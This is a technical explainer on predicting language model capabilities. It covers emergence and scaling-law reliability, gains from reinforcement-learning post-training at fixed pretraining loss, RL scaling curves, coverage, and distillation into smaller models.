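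The settings of a training run also help forecast when a jump will happen. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates needed for induction heads to form, based on how many texts the model sees per update and how long they are. Doubling the number of texts cuts the updates by about 28%, and doubling their length cuts them by about a third. Forecasts like these require knowing in advance which ability to look for and how a network implements it, and nobody knows this for most abilities.

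### How often the trends fail

Most forecasters have only the scores of smaller models to work from. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often those scores form a usable trend. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) showed performance improving smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or followed a steep curve that is hard to extrapolate. Because these 28 tasks include patterns other than jumps, their 61% share is not an estimate of how common jumps are.

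Some of these failures come from the experiment rather than the models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean trend in another's. The two teams used different numbers of answer options, among other things. Another test showed no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

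Multiple-choice scoring weakens the correlation between compute and measured performance. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this effect question by question across five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

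The problem is that accuracy also depends on how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, but fails if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one of them. The probability of wrong options often grows with compute too, and it can vary by several orders of magnitude among questions where the right option has the same probability. The Brier score doesn't solve this, because it also depends on the wrong options. Competition from wrong options may also be why LaMDA's accuracy stayed flat in the work of Wei and colleagues while its loss improved.

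### Predictions that worked, and how far they reached

Trends are more reliable when one team trains all the models in the same way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did so at Apple, with 130 training runs and models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks followed

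−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α differ from one benchmark to another. This is the formula behind the scoring argument, with compute in place of model size. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

The formula, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, predicted accuracy on runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss gave errors roughly three times as large as predicting accuracy directly from compute, because the errors from the two steps compounded.

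This success depends on having a trend to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, and found that extrapolation became reliable only beyond an amount of compute that differed from task to task. Success also depends on the training data, because when they trained models on ordinary web text alone, scores in mathematics and code stayed near chance at the same compute budgets.

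In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) covered a much wider range of models by using ones that others had trained. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. Within a family, the most important factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Compute alone predicted scores poorly across families because families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

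The team then fitted S-shaped curves to predict scores from these factors on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They used only the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP). For arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores. The curves predicted the scores of larger models well, often when the models used to fit them scored only slightly above chance. These larger models included Llama-2 70B, which was trained with ten times the compute of the main limit. The team also published predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and these held up for Llama 3.1 405B, which took hundreds of times as much compute as Llama-2 7B.

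Ruan and colleagues showed that a model's scores on standard benchmarks predict its scores on supposedly emergent tasks, which is strong evidence against isolated, inexplicable leaps. But the prediction for a large model uses that model's own benchmark scores. To forecast a model's results before training it, someone would first have to predict those scores from its compute, and the relation between compute and scores differs between model families.

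The hardest case is a task on which every existing model is still at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a signal there. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that could barely do a task from a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned them on it. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, meaning earlier in pretraining, and more fine-tuning data moved the bend earlier still. The position of the bend followed

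E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which improvement begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

The team checked these predictions against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models that had made the jump. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then left out the later copies of the small model to measure how early the method worked. It located the jump using models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

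An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a nearly threefold error in model size, judging by a trial on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark that all the Llama-2 models failed almost completely. The method placed the jump 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. Snell and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that point, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no Llama-2 model that large, so nobody can check the forecast.

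Forecasts can reach much further ahead when smaller models already have some success at a task. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems. Forecasts of abilities that smaller models don't yet show have a lead of only two to four times in compute.

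### Where the two sides now stand

The two sides are closer than they were in 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who made the original scoring argument, also co-wrote the work on multiple-choice tests, which found that a continuous score doesn't make those tests predictable. Defenders of emergence accept that pretraining loss falls smoothly. Both sides can accept the Apple result that scores on a task follow a regular curve once they are clearly above chance, provided the training recipe stays the same.

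Researchers still disagree about what is happening in a model while its score stays flat. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues see mainly a measurement problem. They think the probability of the right answer already follows a trend, and that forecasters also need to learn to predict how probable the wrong answers are. Du and colleagues think that some abilities are absent until the loss is low enough, and that extrapolating from weaker models won't reveal all of them. Zhao and colleagues partly disagree with both. They argue that the jumps are real, because a model either has or hasn't learned certain concepts, but that the chance of learning them changes gradually with size. In their view, a forecast for the next model should therefore give a probability of success rather than a score.

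The fine-tuning results could fit any of these views, because it isn't clear what fine-tuning does to a model that still performs at chance. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or brings out an ability the model already has.

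## What post-training adds to an unchanged base model

The most direct way to see what post-training adds is to compare finished models whose base models had nearly the same pretraining loss. Outsiders couldn't do this for the leading commercial models until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their losses. Kaplan compared both companies' losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts.

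| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. Within OpenAI's models, the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed. Epoch AI calculates that the best models without long reasoning gained about 6 points a year on the public index, so a 22-point gain would have taken them more than three and a half years. The two reasoning models score similarly on the public index, about 143 for o1 and 147 for o3.

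GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's main objection to limits based on loss, which is that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained only 2.9 points over its predecessor at the same loss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with an option to reason at length, gained another 7.6. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while loss fell by 0.002, although both were already reasoning models. So gains at nearly constant loss continued after models began to reason at length.

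Two models with the same loss on code may not share a base model, since developers could have changed the midtraining data without affecting that loss. Anthropic also tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public ones, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports the same conclusion with a larger sample, 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's index score from the model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall improvement of 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that a loss measured on code is misleading because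 developers now train models on more code. Ivanov tested this by using web text or miscellaneous documents instead, which made little difference.

The release date in Ivanov's formula stands for everything that improved over time apart from perplexity, including longer reasoning, so not all of the 6.9 points come from post-training. But the figure also leaves out the initial gain from learning to reason at length, because all 19 models could already do it.

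### Large gains from a small share of the compute

Epoch AI measured that initial gain on individual benchmarks by comparing GPT-4o with o1 at its high reasoning setting. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark, it rose from 50% to 95%, a tenfold drop in the share of wrong answers. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the figure or confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o.

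DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, applied RL directly to a base model it had already released, without first training it on worked examples. According to Epoch AI, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 rounds of RL.

Estimates of the compute used for this RL differ by a factor of about five. Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75%, citing DeepSeek's report of 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. That percentage seems to be a ratio of GPU-hours, which implies about 2.7 million hours of pretraining. For Epoch AI's figure to be right as well, the RL would have had to perform about five times as many operations per GPU-hour as pretraining did. RL usually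 performs fewer, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data while a model generates text. The lower figure is therefore more likely.

### How rewarding right answers produces long reasoning

RL on checkable problems repeats one short cycle thousands of times. In the standard set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, the software picks 48 mathematics problems and has the model write 16 answers to each. The answers differ because the model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. A program then checks each final answer and gives it a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Next, the software calculates how much better each answer did than the others to the same problem:

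advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

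The reward depends only on the final answer, but the update changes the probability of everything the model wrote. Habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a failed approach can therefore spread without being rewarded directly. Base models occasionally do these things because people do them in the text the models learned from. Suppose a model checks its work in 30% of its answers, and gets 50% of those right but only 30% of the others. The average reward is then 0.36. Answers with a check average 0.14 above this, and answers without one average 0.06 below. Each round of training therefore makes checking slightly more common, and after thousands of rounds the model does it routinely.

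Answers also get longer, because checks and second attempts take tokens. They can get so long that training slows down or becomes unstable. Khatri and colleagues therefore stopped the model's reasoning after 12,288 tokens by inserting a one-sentence notice that time was up and an answer was due.

Checking has a large effect on tests that accept only a fully correct answer, because one uncorrected error can make the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 36% of 20-step problems, if errors are independent. If it learns to catch and fix half of its errors, even if it learns no new mathematics, its effective accuracy per step rises to 97.5% and it solves 60% of such problems. If it catches and fixes four in five, it solves 82%.

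RL also changes which method a model tries first. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 48,000 mathematics problems. Across 240 test questions, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 after RL. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model tried three approaches in its 16 answers, including an efficient one based on binary search. After RL, all 16 answers used the binary search. A shift like this is enough to raise a score, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

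The benefits of post-training in one subject don't always carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues gave a Google Gemma model the same mathematics training as Qwen. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance in every other subject. A 22-point rise in an index that combines many benchmarks therefore suggests that OpenAI's training for o1 and o3 covered far more than mathematics, or that those models generalised better than these small ones.

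### Whether more pretraining would have done as well

Epoch AI claims that if OpenAI had spent o1's extra compute on more pretraining instead, performance would barely have changed. The scaling law supports this, since with an exponent of 0.1, as in the invented example at the start, 10% more compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about 1%.

GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on how much capability extra pretraining adds, since OpenAI gave it much more pretraining than GPT-4o and it scored 10 points higher. OpenAI hasn't published either model's compute. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much, and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then 10% more pretraining would add about 0.4 points. If it took only three times as much, the gain would be about 0.9 points. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the 10 points will have come from better data and methods.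 By comparison, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o.

So the claim holds for the same budget. The same rough calculation suggests that pretraining could have reached o1's score with between five and 35 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, assuming the trend continued that far. The comparison also doesn't show that RL matters more than pretraining overall, because over 90% of the compute went into the base model that RL started from.

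### How much comes from thinking longer

The move from GPT-4o to o1 changed two things at once. OpenAI trained o1 with RL, and o1 also writes far more than GPT-4o before it answers. A count of training compute leaves out the compute used for the extra writing. In the earlier example, training a model with 70 billion parameters took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At two operations per parameter per token, a 10,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the training compute, but about 4.5 billion such answers would together use as much compute as training did.

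Dividing the credit between RL and longer reasoning is hard because each makes the other more useful. Suppose a model had these scores:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 45% |
| After RL | 50% | 80% |

Together, RL and longer answers add 40 points. RL adds 10 points when tested on short answers and 35 when tested on long ones. Both measurements are correct, because the model makes little use of the extra tokens before RL, and short answers leave it too little room to make full use of what it learned from RL.

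These numbers are invented, but Khatri and colleagues found evidence of such an interaction. They trained one model with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer and another with a limit of 32,000. The model with the higher limit improved more slowly at first, then overtook the other and was on course for a higher final score. The extra length helped only after the model had had enough RL to use it.

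The comparisons in this section control for inference compute to different degrees:

| Comparison | Inference compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 on science and mathematics | Much higher for o1 |
| R1-Zero before and after RL | Rose during training as answers got longer |
| Equal-loss models on AECI | Differs between models |
| Khatri and colleagues, within one training run | Same upper limit on length throughout |
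| Cheng and colleagues, before and after RL | Same upper limit, usually 32,768 tokens |

None of them holds inference compute strictly fixed, because even under a shared limit a model can learn to use more of the tokens it is allowed. The runs with a limit still show that RL does more than let models write without limit, since their scores kept improving when no answer could contain more than 12,288 tokens of reasoning. The published figures for o1 and o3 don't allow the effect of RL to be cleanly separated from the effect of inference compute.

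Tools can also raise a model's scores without changing its training compute. Epoch AI found that o3 scored much higher with tools than without them, although its parameters were the same. A model that can run a short program doesn't have to do a long calculation token by token, and one that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised every fact. Claude Code gives Anthropic's models a similar advantage by letting them work with a user's files and other software. Tools aren't part of post-training, but models can learn in post-training when to use them, so the effects of tools and post-training overlap. Comparing the scores of a model with tools and one without therefore doesn't show what post-training alone contributed.

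### Whether gains from RL are smooth

Within a single training run, capability rises fairly smoothly with RL compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, to find out what curve it follows. Every 100 rounds, they tested the model on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. The share of right answers, R, fitted this formula:

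R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

In an invented example, the model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1:

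| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.0% | |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 6.7 |
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 |
| 8,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 |
| 16,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 |
| 32,000 | 57.6% | 2.1 |

Doubling the compute helps most around the midpoint and less and less after that. Nothing in the curve is sudden.

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a single run and predicted the scores for the next 50,000. The actual scores stayed close to the prediction. The forecast also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they fitted the formula to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted scores up to 45,000. They left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curve less stable, so the formula doesn't describe the very start of RL.

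Capability that rises smoothly with RL compute can look like a jump when plotted against total training compute. Suppose pretraining took 10^25 FLOP and the developer increases RL from 1% of that to 10%. RL compute grows tenfold, but the total grows by only 9%. In the invented example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours of RL raises the score from 33% to 53%. Plotted against total compute, those 20 points would form an almost vertical line. This is a large part of why reasoning models broke the earlier relation between compute and capability. Developers had started to put more compute into a stage of training that had previously received very little, so the first tenfold increases added little to the total.

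### Why training recipes have different ceilings

The ceiling A depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes from several developers and found that some levelled off well below others, however far they extended the curve.

One cause was rounding. Developers often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the model, and the two can give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update relies on the ratio between the model's current probability for a token and its probability when it wrote that token, so even small mismatches distort what the model learns. More training doesn't remove this error. When the team had both programs use more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

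The rule for handling large changes in that ratio also affected the ceiling. To keep training stable, a common rule called DAPO ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. An alternative called CISPO limits the token's weight but still lets the model learn from it. CISPO reached a considerably higher ceiling, perhaps because the tokens that DAPO ignores include some of the most useful ones for training.

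Longer answers, larger batches of problems and a larger model each raised the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute. Some other choices, such as how to average the update across answers, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

The effects of individual training choices don't simply add up. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then undid them one at a time. Most of these runs had nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe and differed mainly in efficiency. Lower numerical precision, for example, hardly hurt the small model under the combined recipe but did hurt the mixture-of-experts model. A fitted ceiling therefore describes one combination of model, data and method, and doesn't set a limit on what RL can achieve.

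The best recipe at a small scale may also not be the best at a large one. Smaller batches often led at first and then fell behind. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, found a similar reversal across more than 1,200 runs. They compared PPO, which trains a second network (the critic) to estimate how well the model is doing, with GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem. The critic was worth the extra compute when compute was limited, but when compute was plentiful, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute.

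### How far the trends reach

The formula is less reliable when a model is tested on kinds of problems it did not train on. Cheng and colleagues fitted the first 200 rounds of their Qwen runs with both the S-shaped curve above and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly, and on most tests they were hard to tell apart. They then continued the runs to round 350, nearly doubling the compute.

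The predictions held up well for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but were more erratic for programming and planning. The run trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, in line with the S-shaped curve. A good fit early in training therefore can't show whether a ceiling is near. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that, in a simplified model where RL gradually shifts probability towards methods that work, both curves can approximate the same process over a limited stretch.

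These forecasts extend to two or three times the compute, a short range compared with the growth in RL budgets. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The AECI score rose by 6.5 points between the same models, less than half the gain from GPT-4o to o1. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If o1's RL compute was just under 10% of its pretraining compute, a single tenfold increase would bring RL close to the size of the pretraining run. Further increases in RL would then noticeably raise total training compute, and the gains would no longer appear to take so little extra compute.

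Progress didn't slow after the first gains. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the public index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI, whereas the usual explanation for Anthropic's speedup is that coding agents had begun to accelerate AI research.

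The evidence for this explanation is thin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already reasoned at length in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic's large increase in RL compute came some months after its first reasoning model. Under any explanation, a single S-shaped curve can't produce steady gains for two years, so developers must have kept raising the ceiling, whether through better recipes, longer reasoning, a wider range of problems or stronger base models.

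## What post-training needs from the base model

The same post-training can greatly improve one base model and barely help another. Before DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it tried RL on two smaller models, a standard one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, neither made meaningful progress on the AIME mathematics competition. Their answers got longer but tended to be repetitive, and the extra length didn't improve their reasoning. RL brought large gains only when the team used models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

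### Why a model can't learn from constant failure

The simplest explanation is that RL learns only from differences in reward, so a problem teaches the model nothing if all its answers are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)^16

R1-Zero's training used 32 problems per round, with 16 answers to each. If all the problems were equally hard, the number that could teach the model something in each round would depend on p like this:

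| Success rate per answer | Chance of a success in 16 answers | Useful problems per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

In the top row, a useful problem comes up about once in 20 rounds. In the bottom row, most problems are useful every time.

A rare success has a strong effect. A single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, compared with +1.7 for each right answer when there are four. The update makes similar answers more likely, so further successes come sooner. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening when a model was trained on a single hard problem. The model often earned no reward until one attempt happened to succeed, and then it improved quickly.

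A modest gain in the base model can therefore be enough for RL to start working. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and errors are independent. Raising accuracy per step from 71% to 79% raises the chance of a full solution from about 0.1% to about 1%. A test of 100 such problems would barely distinguish the two models, because the weaker one would usually solve none and the stronger one about one. But the stronger model would find roughly nine times as many useful problems in RL, and could be far ahead after training.

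More attempts can compensate for a weak base model, but the number needed can be large. For an even chance of at least one success, a model with a low success rate p needs about 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 at a success rate of 1% and 6,900 at 0.01%.

Problems without a learning signal are common. Qu and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model try each problem in a widely used mathematics training set 32 times, and it solved fewer than half of them even once. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of a model's answers to short programming problems earned no reward, and that 74% of its groups of four answers gave no learning signal. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 47% of the groups would have given no signal, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain problems.

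Long tasks make this worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes using RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Training was stable, but the average reward went from 0.196 at round 16 to 0.181 at round 146. Learning was also difficult because the run had only about 280 tasks, and because a single reward at the end of an attempt can't show which of about ten commands made the difference.

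Larger models usually get past this stage more easily. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model struggled to start learning when only complete success earned a reward, while a 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly and reached a higher final score. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learned more from the same RL compute and data, though each increase in size helped less than the last.

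### Coverage, and why loss can miss it

Theorists call the property that matters here coverage. Roughly, it is how much probability the base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, π* gives the probabilities of the best model that training could produce, and π_base gives those of the base model. If the best model gives an answer a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 0.01%, the ratio is 5,000. C is roughly the number of answers someone would have to sample from the base model to get a good one.

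Foster and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, any training algorithm has to sample about C answers, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Some algorithms need far fewer graded answers, but they still have to generate the full number. In this setting, training effectively changes only the last layer, and the algorithm can explore only by sampling from the model. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut in which the developer supplies good answers from elsewhere.

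Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a related measure that applies to a model's answers as a whole:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N

The answers y come from a reference distribution π, such as the training data or a model that does the task well. Cov_N is the share of these answers that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the reference is, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues proved that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. The link to RL is less well understood, but standard RL also depends on the model finding good answers by sampling.

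Pretraining loss can miss coverage because the loss is an average, while coverage depends on the answers to which the model gives the least probability. In this invented example, each question has one right answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 5% on every question | 100% on four-fifths of questions, 0.005% on the rest |
| Average loss per answer | 3.0 | 2.0 |
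| Score on the first attempt | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of a success in 16 attempts on B's hard questions | 56% | 0.08% |

With enough RL, model A could overtake model B, even though B has the lower loss and a much higher score. A could learn something about most questions in the first round, while B would learn almost nothing about the fifth of the questions that it gets wrong.

Loss and coverage can also diverge as answers get longer. Small errors in the probabilities of individual tokens add up, so total loss grows with length even if the model still finds good answers about as often. Chen and colleagues observed this on a graph-reasoning task, where excess loss grew in proportion to problem length but coverage ended up about the same. On the same kind of task, they found that loss could keep improving while coverage got worse. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would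 then have picked a worse starting point for sampling.

Their main theorem is more favourable to pretraining. It shows that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage as a by-product, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss suggests. This helps with a given task only if the training data contains good answers for it.

Pretraining loss can also be a good guide to performance after RL when models learn from similar data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute they considered and 0.99 at the largest.

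RL on weakly pretrained chess models brought only limited gains. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute to devote to RL was 5% at a small compute budget and 32% at a large one, because RL helped more once the base model was good enough. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while the number of parameters had a weaker effect. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

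### Learning from a stronger model instead

If a model can't find good answers itself, a developer can use answers from a stronger model for supervised fine-tuning, which is called distillation. The DeepSeek team compared distillation with RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained one version with more than 10,000 rounds of RL and fine-tuned another, without RL, on about 800,000 examples they had prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

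| Test | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation outperformed RL on every test. A worked example gives the model a target at every token, while RL on final answers gives it one reward for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long. The distilled model also didn't have to discover long reasoning by chance. But its training compute doesn't include the compute that went into R1, which produced the examples. Two models with similar compute counts can therefore differ greatly in capability because one had a better teacher.

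Distillation can make even very small models good at a particular kind of task. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an AIME score of 28.9% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small model was still much weaker on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude.

### When long reasoning makes small models worse

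A good teacher isn't always enough. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model on short solutions and another on long ones that included checking and second thoughts. These were the average scores of the Qwen2.5 models on five mathematics tests:

| Parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions |
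|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Long solutions were worse for the three smallest models and better for the three largest. In the Llama models, this change also occurred between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Someone who tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have concluded that long reasoning was harmful, although the largest model gained almost 14 points from it.

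Li and colleagues suspect that the small models knew too little mathematics to follow the long solutions. In support of this, training on long solutions did much less harm to a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The training mostly changed how often models used words such as "wait" and "but". A model can pick up this style without being able to find the mistakes in its reasoning.

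The long and short solutions came from different teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The small models could also learn from long solutions in moderation. When Li and colleagues mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. DeepSeek's distilled models had about a hundred times as many examples, which may also help explain why the smallest one did so well.

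### How the minimum size has fallen

In 2022, models seemed to need about 100 billion parameters to benefit from written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked solutions in the prompt to encourage models to reason step by step. On the word problems in GSM8K, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly.

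Much smaller models can now make good use of written steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether models could keep track of four letters in four boxes as the letters were swapped. With written steps, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters got the final arrangement right about 85% of the time after 24 swaps. Without them, no model with up to 14 billion parameters did better than chance, about 4%, after four or more swaps. The task is simpler than a word problem, but it shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can use its own writing to do something it otherwise can't.

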